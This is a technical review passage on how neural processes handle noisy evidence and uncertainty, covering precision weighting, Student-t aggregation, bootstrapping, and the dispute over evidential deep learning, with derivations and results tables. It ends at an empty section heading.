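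## The case for weighing each piece of evidence by its certainty

Distance from known data describes an input as a whole, so it is less helpful when only one piece of evidence is bad, such as one broken thermometer among four or a ruined X-ray next to a clear written report. A third view is that noise is harmful because the model averages good and bad evidence alike. On this view, the model should attach a variance to each piece of evidence and give less weight to those with a large variance.

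### Two readings that disagree

Suppose two thermometers on the same post read $y_1 = 1.0$ and $y_2 = -2.0$ °C. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and every true temperature $z$ was equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods:

$$p(z \mid y_1, y_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(y_1 - z)^2}{2v_1} - \frac{(y_2 - z)^2}{2v_2}\right).$$

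Collecting the terms in $z^2$ and $z$ shows that this is a normal distribution with variance $v$ and mean $\mu$, where

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{v_1} + \frac{1}{v_2}, \qquad \mu = v\left(\frac{y_1}{v_1} + \frac{y_2}{v_2}\right).$$

The inverse of a variance is called a precision. The precisions of the readings add up, and each reading's weight is its share of the total, so the rule is called precision weighting.

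| Variance of the 1.0 reading | Variance of the −2.0 reading | Combined mean | Combined variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

If the model assigns a high variance to the poor thermometer, its reading of −2.0 gets only 5% of the weight and has little effect. If the model weights both readings equally, the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.06 and contains neither reading. The 3 °C gap between the readings is 6.7 times the standard deviation that their stated variances imply for the difference, so at least one of those variances is almost certainly wrong. But the formula for $v$ doesn't contain the readings, so the combined variance would be the same 0.05 if both thermometers had read 1.0.

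### Where the variances come from

Volpp and colleagues brought precision weighting into neural processes in 2020, under the name Bayesian aggregation. Tailor, Khan and Nalisnick (2023), in *Exploiting Inferential Structure in Neural Processes*, derive it as a special case of a more general method. The encoder returns a code $r_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each context pair. With a prior of mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, each coordinate of the latent variable has

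$$\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_{i}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \tilde\mu = \tilde\sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_{i}\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

With equal variances and a very wide prior, Bayesian aggregation reduces to the plain average. If all the context variances are very large, the latent variable returns to its prior. Attentive models can't return to the prior this way because their attention weights sum to one. Bayesian aggregation does so only if the encoder outputs large variances for unfamiliar context pairs, and ordinary training doesn't produce this behavior.

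Tailor and colleagues point out that each context point's weight doesn't depend on the other context points, as it would in attention. This is a serious limit for noisy data. A reading of 27 °C at kilometre 4 looks suspicious next to readings of 15 and 13, but the encoder computes its variance from the pair (4, 27) alone. If some training roads were that hot, the encoder can't detect the fault from that pair. Bayesian aggregation can therefore discount readings of a kind that was unreliable in training, but not plausible values from a broken thermometer.

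The sum also treats all errors as independent. A hundred context points, each with a variance of 1, give a combined variance of about 0.01, even if all hundred thermometers share the same calibration error.

### Heavier tails and several peaks

Tailor and colleagues also propose a robust version based on the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a large error is unlikely but not practically impossible. A textbook way to compute with it is to multiply each precision by

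$$w_i = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + d_i^2/\sigma_i^2},$$

where $d_i^2$ is the expected squared distance between $r_i$ and the current estimate of $z$, and a smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails. One then updates the estimate and the multipliers in turn until they settle.

With a very wide prior, ordinary precision weighting of four codes of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −2.0, each with a variance of 0.1, gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.025. The Student-t version with $\nu = 3$ gives a mean of 0.955 and a variance of 0.029. Its multiplier is about 0.04 for −2.0 and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the others. The discount now depends on whether a code agrees with the rest, which is what is needed in the broken thermometer example.

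This requires a majority of the readings to agree. With only the readings 1.0 and −2.0, the correct Student-t answer has one peak near each reading, and a latent variable with a single normal distribution can't represent both peaks.

A mixture prior can have several peaks. Suppose the training roads come from summer and winter days. Tailor and colleagues' mixture aggregation gives each group its own normal prior, updates each by precision weighting, and multiplies the group's prior probability by how well the group explains the context. An ambiguous context then leaves some weight on both groups instead of producing an average day that never occurs. Mixture aggregation doesn't discount individual bad readings, however. Tailor and colleagues report that the mixture and Student-t assumptions improved regression, image completion and robustness at test time.

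A related model, which Ding, Tao and colleagues, in *Neural Mixture Density Processes* (2026), propose, shares a fixed set of prediction networks across all tasks and infers from the context how to mix them. For a single target, the prediction is

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, C) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\alpha_l}{\sum_{k}\alpha_k}\; p_l(y_* \mid x_*),$$

where the $\alpha_l$ come from the context and $p_l$ is the prediction of the $l$-th network. On a mixture of smooth, rough and weakly periodic curves, it had the highest log-likelihood of the eight models compared. Ding and colleagues note that the weights can become nearly equal when a task is far from the training tasks or the context says little, and they suggest the entropy of the weights as a warning sign. Equal weights widen the prediction only where the networks disagree, though, and the experiments didn't include noisy contexts.

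### Precision weighting across modalities

The Multimodal Neural Process of Jung and colleagues applies precision weighting to modalities. For modality $m$, one encoder returns a code $r_i^m$ for stored example $i$, and another returns a variance $s_i^m$. The attention weights $a_i^m$ for the target then average both:

$$r_*^m = \sum_i a_i^m\, r_i^m, \qquad s_*^m = \sum_i a_i^m\, s_i^m.$$

Two further encoders produce a mean $u^m$ and a variance $q^m$ by averaging over the whole memory with equal weights, and these serve as the prior. Each coordinate of the latent variable has

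$$\frac{1}{\sigma_z^2} = \sum_{m}\left(\frac{1}{s_*^m} + \frac{1}{q^m}\right), \qquad \mu_z = \sigma_z^2 \sum_{m}\left(\frac{r_*^m}{s_*^m} + \frac{u^m}{q^m}\right).$$

Jung and colleagues use these formulas to explain the model's robustness. If $s_*^m$ is large, the prior term dominates for that modality, and if $q^m$ is also large, the modality contributes little.

But the target's own features affect the result only through the attention weights. The variance $s_*^m$ is a weighted average of variances that the encoder computed on stored examples, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those, no matter how noisy the target is. And $q^m$ is the same for every target. A noisy modality can therefore lose influence only indirectly, when noise moves its features away from all the stored examples and the kernel attention described earlier spreads its weight evenly over the memory.

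Suppose a single coordinate separates cats, at +1, from dogs, at −1, and there are two modalities. Half of the stored examples are typical, with a variance of 0.1. The other half are hard cases with a variance of 1.0, so the average variance is 0.55. The prior terms are $u^m = 0$ and $q^m = 1$. The first modality is clean and matches typical cats throughout.

| Second modality | Its code | Its variance | Combined mean | Combined variance |
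| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, matches typical cats | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.045 |
| Very noisy, even attention | 0 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.072 |
| Left out altogether | – | – | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| Noisy, happens to match typical dogs | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 |

With even attention, the answer still points clearly to a cat, whereas a plain average of the two codes would be 0.5. The variance is more of a concern because, at 0.072, it is lower than the 0.091 that the clean modality alone would justify, so a ruined X-ray leaves less uncertainty in the latent variable than no X-ray would. The mean also moves towards the neutral value of 0, which probably lowers the class probability, so the final confidence could be too high or too low. If the noise happens to make a cat resemble a dog, the modalities contradict each other, but the variance is as small as if they agreed, as with the two thermometers.

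### What belongs in the memory

In this example, the noisy modality's variance rises only because the memory contains hard cases with large variances. The rule for updating the memory, outlined earlier, favours such cases. In each training batch, and for each class, it replaces stored example $i^*$ with training example $j^*$, where

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{t=1}^{N_T} a_i(t), \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_{jk} - \hat y_{jk})^2.$$

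Here $a_i(t)$ is the attention from training target $t$ to stored example $i$, and $\hat y_{jk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $j$ based on the modality alone. The examples with the largest errors tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and Jung and colleagues suggest in their supplement that storing them reduces overconfidence. Compared with storing random training examples, the rule lowered the ECE on clean data from 0.043 to 0.017 for Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. With noisy modalities, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points, depending on the dataset.

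The rule could backfire if the training data has wrong labels. A cat labelled "dog" produces a large error, so the rule would tend to store it. Attention depends only on the features, and this example has the features of an ordinary cat, so it would keep attracting attention and stay in the memory.

### The noise experiment

Jung and colleagues trained their model on clean features from the six multimodal datasets and added normally distributed noise to half of the modalities at test time. They used ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 10, and averaged over all ways of choosing the noisy half. The levels are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so six of the ten are below 0.5. The averages therefore include a lot of mild noise and don't show the noise level at which each model fails.

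There were seven baselines. Four join all the features into one input: dropout at test time, an ensemble of five networks, the Gaussian process layer of SNGP, and the evidential Turing process. The other three treat the modalities separately:

- An ensemble with one classifier per modality averages their predictions with equal weights.
- Trusted Multi-view Classification has each modality's classifier divide its belief among the classes and an "undecided" share. It then combines the classifiers by Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence from several sources.
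- The multi-view Gaussian process multiplies its modalities' predictive distributions, which for normal distributions is precision weighting.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean data and then averaged over the ten noise levels.

| Dataset | Multimodal Neural Process | Multi-view Gaussian process | Trusted Multi-view Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten (digits) | 99.50 → 98.58 | 98.60 → 97.66 | 98.10 → 82.44 |
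| CUB (birds) | 93.50 → 88.96 | 92.33 → 85.48 | 91.17 → 74.19 |
| PIE (faces) | 95.00 → 93.80 | 92.06 → 90.97 | 91.18 → 62.18 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 93.46 → 92.83 | 93.00 → 92.68 | 91.63 → 71.77 |
| Scene15 (scenes) | 77.90 → 74.14 | 70.00 → 65.74 | 67.68 → 42.52 |
| HMDB (human actions) | 71.97 → 64.11 | 72.30 → 67.02 | 65.17 → 36.61 |

The Multimodal Neural Process has the highest accuracy under noise on every dataset except HMDB, though its lead on Caltech101 is within the variation between runs. Much of its lead over the multi-view Gaussian process is also present without noise. On Scene15, for example, it leads by 8.4 points with noise and 7.9 points without. The two models are about equally robust to noise, with each losing less accuracy than the other on three of the six datasets.

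Trusted Multi-view Classification also weighs modalities by their certainty, but it does badly, probably because its certainty estimates are wrong. A Gaussian process becomes less certain as noise pushes features away from the training data, but an ordinary classifier often stays confident. Dempster's rule can't correct this overconfidence. If one modality assigns 0.9 to "cat" and another assigns 0.9 to "dog", with 0.1 undecided in each, the rule assigns 0.47 to each class and reduces the undecided share to 0.05. Averaging the modalities with equal weights, as the ensemble with one classifier per modality does, lost an average of 15.7 points of accuracy across the six datasets, while weighing them by unreliable certainties lost 22.5.

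### Which part of the model provides the robustness?

Jung and colleagues attribute their model's robustness to the precision weighting, but their ablations, most of which are in the supplement, suggest that it comes from the attention. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Multimodal Neural Process | 88.6 | 85.4 | 3.2 |
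| Modalities averaged with equal weights | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.4 |
| Modalities joined into one vector after attention | 84.0 | 79.4 | 4.6 |
| Kernel attention with softmax | 78.3 | 71.8 | 6.6 |
| Dot-product attention with sparsemax | 84.9 | 74.0 | 10.9 |
| Dot-product attention with softmax | 82.3 | 63.3 | 19.0 |
| Multi-view Gaussian process | 86.4 | 83.3 | 3.1 |
| Evidential Turing process | 85.8 | 60.6 | 25.2 |

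Replacing precision weighting with an equal average lowers accuracy by a similar amount with and without noise, so the accuracy lost to noise hardly changes. This is clearest on HMDB, where precision weighting raised accuracy from 57.8% to 72.0% on clean inputs and from 49.6% to 64.1% on noisy ones. Replacing the kernel attention with the usual dot product and softmax, however, makes the accuracy lost to noise six times as large.

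This fits the formulas. Kernel attention turns a badly corrupted modality into a nearly neutral code before the modalities are combined, and a neutral code does limited harm even when all modalities are weighted equally. Dot-product attention can return the code of a wrong class at full strength, and precision weighting then has no large variance by which to discount it. The ablations support discounting bad evidence, but most of the discounting happens when the model compares the target with its memory.

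All these figures are accuracies, and the supplement doesn't give ECE under added noise either. The low ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs isn't a substitute for that measurement, because the model was trained on those types of corruption.

### Checking the context against itself

Precision weighting ignores conflicts between readings, but a model can detect them by predicting each reading from a sample of the others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping Neural Processes*, build this into the network. The model makes a prediction in four steps:

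1. It draws several new context sets from the original one, with replacement, so that each leaves out some points and repeats others.
2. From each new set, it predicts the output at every original context position, with mean $\hat\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$, and computes the scaled error $\varepsilon_i = (y_i - \hat\mu_i)/\hat\sigma_i$.
3. It draws from these errors at random, again with replacement, and builds an artificial context with outputs $\tilde y_i = \hat\mu_i + \hat\sigma_i\tilde\varepsilon_i$.
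4. It encodes each artificial context together with the original, makes one prediction from each pair, and averages the predictive distributions.

If the context doesn't fit what the network learned, the errors are large, so the artificial contexts differ greatly and the averaged prediction should widen. Lee and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proof. They also found that the procedure worked poorly on a neural process trained in the ordinary way, without artificial contexts.

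In the mismatch tests, models trained on smooth random curves predicted periodic curves and curves with heavy-tailed noise. The table gives the average log-likelihood at the targets.

| Model | Smooth curves | Periodic curves | Heavy-tailed noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent neural process | 0.420 | −1.338 | −0.792 |
| Ensemble of conditional neural processes | 0.521 | −1.384 | −1.129 |
| Bootstrapping neural process | 0.526 | −1.082 | −0.630 |
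| Attentive neural process | 0.842 | −4.357 | −1.776 |
| Ensemble of attentive conditional models | 0.847 | −4.598 | −1.991 |
| Bootstrapping attentive neural process | 0.851 | −3.275 | −1.718 |

Bootstrapping helps in every column, and more than an ensemble does. But a plain latent neural process scores far better on the mismatched data than the attentive model with bootstrapping. Under heavy-tailed noise, bootstrapping improves the attentive model's score by only 0.06, about as much as results vary between runs.

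Attention probably weakens the check because of in-context overfitting. When the resampled context includes a bad reading, the model copies it and the error looks small. The error is large only when the resampled context leaves the reading out, which happens about 37% of the time for a large context.

Shuffling the errors has a drawback too. If the thermometer at kilometre 4 is broken, shuffling may assign its large error to the thermometer at kilometre 1 in one artificial context and to the one at kilometre 7 in another. The model can become less certain about the whole road, but the procedure doesn't identify which reading to ignore.

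### Giving hard data more weight

Liu, Jing and Yu, in *Neural Processes with Stability* (2023), improve performance under noise with nearly the opposite strategy. They train an ordinary neural process, select data that it mostly predicts well, and split that data into $K$ parts. They then retrain on a weighted sum of the loss on all the data and the losses with each part removed in turn. This gives more weight to the hard data, which includes many noisy points.

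With noise on 15% of the data, the attentive model's log-likelihood on smooth curves was 0.415 with ordinary training, 0.433 with bootstrapping and 0.436 with the new loss. On periodic curves with the same noise, the scores were −5.32, −4.25 and −4.05. A method that emphasises hard data also produces gains of this kind, so they don't show that a method can identify bad evidence.

The theory behind the method is also weaker than it sounds. Liu and colleagues call a model stable if its training loss is likely to be close to its loss on new data, and they prove that adding a loss on harder data makes a model more stable. In the proof, though, the added loss narrows the gap for a given network by raising the training loss, while the loss on new data stays the same.

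### Correcting the latent variable

Errors can also enter after the aggregation, because the distribution $q(z \mid C)$ that the encoder returns is only an approximation to the correct answer under the model,

$$p(z \mid C) \propto p(z)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

Rényi neural processes aim to reduce the influence, during training, of a context-only distribution that fits the task badly. They replace the KL divergence behind the usual training bound with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$ and equals the KL divergence at $\alpha = 1$. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the Rényi divergence is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 halves the penalty for a difference between their means.

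Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Scaling for Neural Processes*, found that the encoder's distribution over $z$ is frequently miscalibrated. They leave the trained network unchanged and correct its draws of $z$ at test time with a sequential Monte Carlo sampler. The sampler keeps a population of draws, favours those that better match the correct distribution, and moves them step by step towards it, using neural networks to propose the moves. They report large improvements in both prediction and calibration.

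However, a more exact answer under the model's assumptions is not always more robust. Suppose the decoder learned from clean data that reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A curve that passes through 17 °C at kilometre 4 then loses $10^2/(2 \times 0.25) = 200$ units of log-likelihood for missing the broken thermometer's 27 °C. Unless the prior penalizes a hot spot just as heavily, the corrected draws will move towards the bad reading. If the decoder used a Student-t distribution with $\nu = 3$ and a scale of 0.5, the same miss would lower the log-likelihood by only about 10 units, and the other thermometers could outweigh it.

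## The case for separating what is random from what is unknown

Distance-aware codes, precision weighting and training on noise all produce a single predictive distribution, and its width alone doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. For example, a model can assign 50% to "3" and 50% to "8" for both the smudged digit and the letter B from earlier. On a fourth view, a model is trustworthy only if it reports data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately. High data uncertainty would then point to a noisy input, and high model uncertainty to an input unlike the training data.

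### Splitting the variance

For a draw $z$ of the latent variable, let $m(z)$ be the predicted mean at some target and $s^2(z)$ the predicted variance. Given $z$, the average of $y^2$ is $s^2(z) + m(z)^2$. Averaging this over $z$ and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z[s^2(z)] + \mathbb{E}_z[m(z)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_z[m(z)]\big)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[s^2(z)]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z(m(z))}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

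This is the law of total variance. Suppose that only two temperature curves are plausible on the road, and that they are equally likely:

| Target | Means of the two curves | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilometre 5, a gusty spot | 15.8 and 16.2 °C | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Kilometre 15, beyond all training roads | 15.2 and 16.8 °C | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

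Both forecasts have a mean of 16 °C and a variance of 1. More thermometers would barely reduce the uncertainty at kilometre 5 but could remove most of it at kilometre 15.

For a classifier, let $p$ be the probability of a class under one draw and $\bar p$ its average over draws. The two terms are $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, which add up to $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$. The smudged digit and the letter B both have a total of 0.25 for the class "3", so only the split could distinguish them.

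A latent neural process can estimate both terms, but it needs many draws of $z$. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced for classifiers in 2018, is meant to estimate both in a single pass. The network returns a distribution over the class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet, whose parameters act like votes for each class. One vote each for "3" and "8" gives 50% for both, and so do fifty votes each, but fifty votes concentrate the distribution much more tightly around 50%.

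### Total calibration

The Evidential Turing Process of Kandemir and colleagues combines evidential learning with a neural process. It aims for what they call total calibration, which requires one classifier to do well on three scores: log-likelihood for model misfit, ECE for class overlap, and AUROC for foreign inputs (their term is "domain mismatch").

They argue that this takes two kinds of random variable. A global variable $\theta$, such as the weights of a Bayesian neural network, is shared by all inputs. More training data narrows its distribution, and far from the data, values of $\theta$ that fit equally well can give different predictions, which helps with detection. A local variable $\pi$ holds the class probabilities of one input. Its distribution doesn't narrow with more training images, but they expect it to give a steadier estimate of class overlap. With both variables, the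 variance for a class has three terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{reducible model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{irreducible model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(1-\pi) \mid \theta\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}}.$$

The next table shows this calculation for three images. Each has an average probability of 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog" over two equally likely values of $\theta$.

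| Votes for cat and dog | Reducible | Irreducible | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 under both values | 0 | 0.002 | 0.248 |
| 1 and 1 under both values | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 45 and 5 under one, 5 and 45 under the other | 0.160 | 0.002 | 0.088 |

An ambiguous but familiar image should produce the top row. A foreign image could produce either of the other two, and it isn't settled which. The paper attributes the detection of foreign inputs to the global variable, which corresponds to the reducible term, but in their conference slides Kandemir and colleagues match domain mismatch to the irreducible term.

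### A memory that replaces the context set

The model's memory consists of cells, each holding one number per class. An encoder turns an image into a code $v(x)$, and dot-product attention between the code and the cells returns a weighted average of the cells. This average determines the prior votes for the image. During training, a random part of each batch serves as the context set $D_C$ and updates every cell $m$:

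$$m \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\Big[\tanh\Big(\gamma\, m + (1-\gamma)\sum_{(x,y) \in D_C} \phi(x)\,\big[\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \mathrm{softmax}(v(x))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the attention weight between the image and the cell, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the cell's old content remains. The expectation is over the global variable $Z$, which adds random variation to the cells. Each cell thus takes in both the true labels and the current class probabilities of images that match it. At test time, the model needs only the new image, because the cells already summarise the context.

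### Results on five tasks

Kandemir and colleagues compared their model with a Bayesian neural network, the original evidential network, and an "evidential neural process" they designed. The tasks, with the out-of-distribution data for each in parentheses, were sentiment in IMDB film reviews (random words), Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing (handwritten digits), SVHN (CIFAR images), CIFAR-10 (SVHN) and CIFAR-100 (TinyImageNet). Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

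| Model | IMDB | Fashion MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian network | 0.144 / 0.609 | 0.067 / 0.759 | 0.065 / 0.862 | 0.055 / 0.841 | 0.152 / 0.972 |
| Evidential network | 0.411 / 0.551 | 0.037 / 0.775 | 0.040 / 0.909 | 0.090 / 0.792 | 0.053 / 0.896 |
| Evidential neural process | 0.008 / 0.537 | 0.060 / 0.889 | 0.107 / 0.924 | 0.072 / 0.814 | 0.397 / 1.000 |
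| Evidential Turing Process | 0.031 / 0.591 | 0.026 / 0.900 | 0.026 / 0.900 | 0.027 / 0.821 | 0.066 / 0.996 |

The Turing process also had the best log-likelihood on all five tasks. Its comparison with the Bayesian network on CIFAR-10 is the most informative, because both misclassified 15.3% of the images but the Turing process had half the ECE. The evidential neural process had a lower ECE than the Turing process on IMDB only because it performed at chance there, with 50% errors on two classes and a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, the same as giving each class a 50% probability.

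The Turing process is less impressive at detection, where it has the highest AUROC only on Fashion MNIST. The claim that it is always among the top performers depends on a rule that counts two models as tied if their averages overlap within three standard deviations. On SVHN, the intervals for 0.900 and 0.924 barely touch.

These experiments don't test the separation of what is random from what is unknown, because every model detected out-of-distribution inputs by the entropy of its averaged prediction, which mixes all the terms. They also don't isolate the effects of the local and global variables, since the evidential network, for instance, lacks the memory and uses a different loss. The evidential neural process received no context at test time, only random values around a fixed point, so it is a weak stand-in for a neural process with a context memory.

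Kandemir and colleagues then tested the models on images with 19 types of corruption. On corrupted Fashion MNIST and SVHN, the Turing process had the lowest ECE at every severity, although the corruptions hardly affected accuracy on SVHN. CIFAR-10-C was harder:

| Severity | Bayesian network | Evidential network | Evidential neural process | Evidential Turing Process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
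| 1 | 0.076 | 0.104 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.141 |

The Turing process has the lowest ECE under mild corruption, but at severity 5 its ECE is five times its value on clean images and higher than those of both other evidential models. It also misclassifies 42% of the images at that severity, so this is where a user would most need accurate probabilities. The evidential network's ECE stays near 0.10 throughout, but Kandemir and colleagues don't report the sign of the error. (The Turing process was also a weak baseline under the multimodal noise described earlier.)

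### A hierarchical output for regression

Pandey and Yu (2022), in *Evidential Conditional Neural Processes*, applied the evidential idea to regression. In place of the usual mean and variance, their decoder returns four numbers, $\gamma, v, \alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over the mean and variance:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\gamma, \sigma^2/v\big), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta).$$

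The two kinds of uncertainty then follow without sampling:

$$\text{data} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{model} = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{\beta}{v(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Here $v$ acts as the number of earlier observations behind the predicted mean. Averaging over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution for $y$, with centre $\gamma$, squared scale $s^2 = \beta(1+v)/(v\alpha)$ and $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom.

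The heavy tails reduce the influence of outliers during training, through the same multiplier as in Student-t aggregation, with $\nu = 2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, a target's weight is 1 for an error of one scale unit and 0.07 for an error of ten. Pandey and Yu tested this by adding a large offset to one target in every training task and evaluating on clean tasks. Errors grew sharply with the offset in the ordinary conditional and attentive models but hardly changed in the evidential versions. Pandey and Yu acknowledge that a conditional neural process with a Student-t output could in theory be equally robust. The guarantee covers only outliers among the training targets, so it doesn't help with a broken thermometer in the context set at test time.

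On clean image completion from 50 pixels, the evidential version raised the conditional model's log-likelihood from 0.710 to 0.734 on handwritten digits and from 0.660 to 0.694 on CelebA. With attention, the gains were 0.011 and 0.002. Pandey and Yu also report much better "inclusion", the share of true values within one predicted variance of the mean, which rose from 0.622 to 0.828 on the digits. But wider predictions always raise this score, and because it uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, no fixed score would indicate good calibration.

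Two tests concern the split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. In the first, models trained on sine curves between −5 and 5 made predictions between 5 and 10. Both the conditional model and its evidential version were wrong, but the conditional model stayed confident while the evidential version returned high model uncertainty. In the second, adding noise to the context outputs raised the data uncertainty, as it should. Pandey and Yu report only the data uncertainty for this test. Model uncertainty equals data uncertainty divided by $v$, so it would have risen too unless $v$ also rose.

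### Which part of the loss sets the split?

The log-likelihood can't determine the split, because the Student-t distribution depends on only three quantities and the decoder returns four. With $\alpha = 3$ and the same $\gamma$, the following two outputs predict exactly the same distribution for $y$:

| $v$ | $\beta$ | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
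| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Any set of outcomes gets the same score under both, so two penalties in the training loss have to settle the matter. One is $\lambda_1 |y - \gamma|\,(v + \alpha + 1/\beta)$, which discourages confident errors. The other is $\lambda_2 v D$, where $D$ is the distance from the target to the nearest context point. If the network is flexible enough, minimising the penalties for a given predictive distribution yields

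$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s^2\alpha\,\big(1 + \lambda_2 D/(\lambda_1 \bar e)\big)}},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average absolute error. For the distribution in the table, with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, model uncertainty is 0.77 of the total 1.25 at a context point and 0.96 at a distance of 3. With $\lambda_2$ ten times as large, it is 1.13 at that distance. At a context point, the ratio of model to data uncertainty is $\sqrt{s^2\alpha}$, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would multiply it by about 1.8.

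The distance penalty is therefore largely responsible for the high model uncertainty beyond the training range. Pandey and Yu say openly that this is its purpose, and it may be a sensible rule for sine curves. They add that images and videos may need a better measure of distance, which again raises the problem of choosing which distances matter.

Training on two readings at the same position could determine the split between noise and uncertainty about $\mu$ from real data. The readings have independent noise but share the same $\mu$, so their covariance is exactly $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$. The evidential loss scores each target separately, so it doesn't use this covariance. A latent neural process can use it because its targets share one draw of $z$ during training.

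### The dispute over evidential learning

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman raised the general objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that data contain outcomes but no "true" model uncertainty to learn from. The settings of the method therefore largely determine the estimate of that uncertainty.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in the earlier proofs but reached a sharper version of the same conclusion. Many evidential classifiers minimise an expected loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty that pulls the votes towards a prior $\alpha_0$. If the true class probabilities of an image are $\eta(x)$, the best possible votes for several of these methods are

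$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \frac{\eta(x)}{\lambda}.$$

Model uncertainty changes with $\lambda$ but not with the number of training examples. For an image that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog otherwise, and a prior of one vote for each class, $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 91 votes for cat and 11 for dog, with a model uncertainty of 0.0009. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 gives 10 and 2 votes, with a model uncertainty of 0.011. The estimated data uncertainty also rises, from 0.095 to 0.128, although the true value is 0.09 in both cases.

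Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real images. As the training set grew, accuracy improved but the reported model uncertainty stayed almost constant. Evidential methods can still detect out-of-distribution images because they learn to assign high evidence to familiar ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, smaller values of $\lambda$ improved detection.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reach a similar verdict for regression. They accept that evidential scores can rank inputs, which is all that detection needs, but in their view the values don't measure how much the model has yet to learn. The methods they list as analysed include one by Pandey and Yu that has a distance penalty and is probably the evidential neural process.

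Some researchers have tried to repair the approach. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspect that the penalty ties data and model uncertainty together, and conclude that training on out-of-distribution examples makes a difference. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) addresses accuracy, finding that evidential networks fail to learn from some training examples and adding a term to the loss to correct this. That failure may explain why the evidential network misclassified 45% of CIFAR-100 images in the Turing process experiments, against 30% for the Bayesian network, but correcting it doesn't make the split between data and model uncertainty identifiable.

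Shen and colleagues themselves give the most direct answer. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce how much those networks' predictions vary. More data makes the networks agree on familiar images, so the model uncertainty shrinks as it should. This method was nearly the best in their tests of detection and of spotting misclassified images. However, it requires training several networks first, which evidential learning was supposed to avoid. The dispute is still active. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), which takes a Bayesian perspective, cites both Bengs and colleagues and Shen and colleagues.

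### Does the criticism apply to the Turing process?

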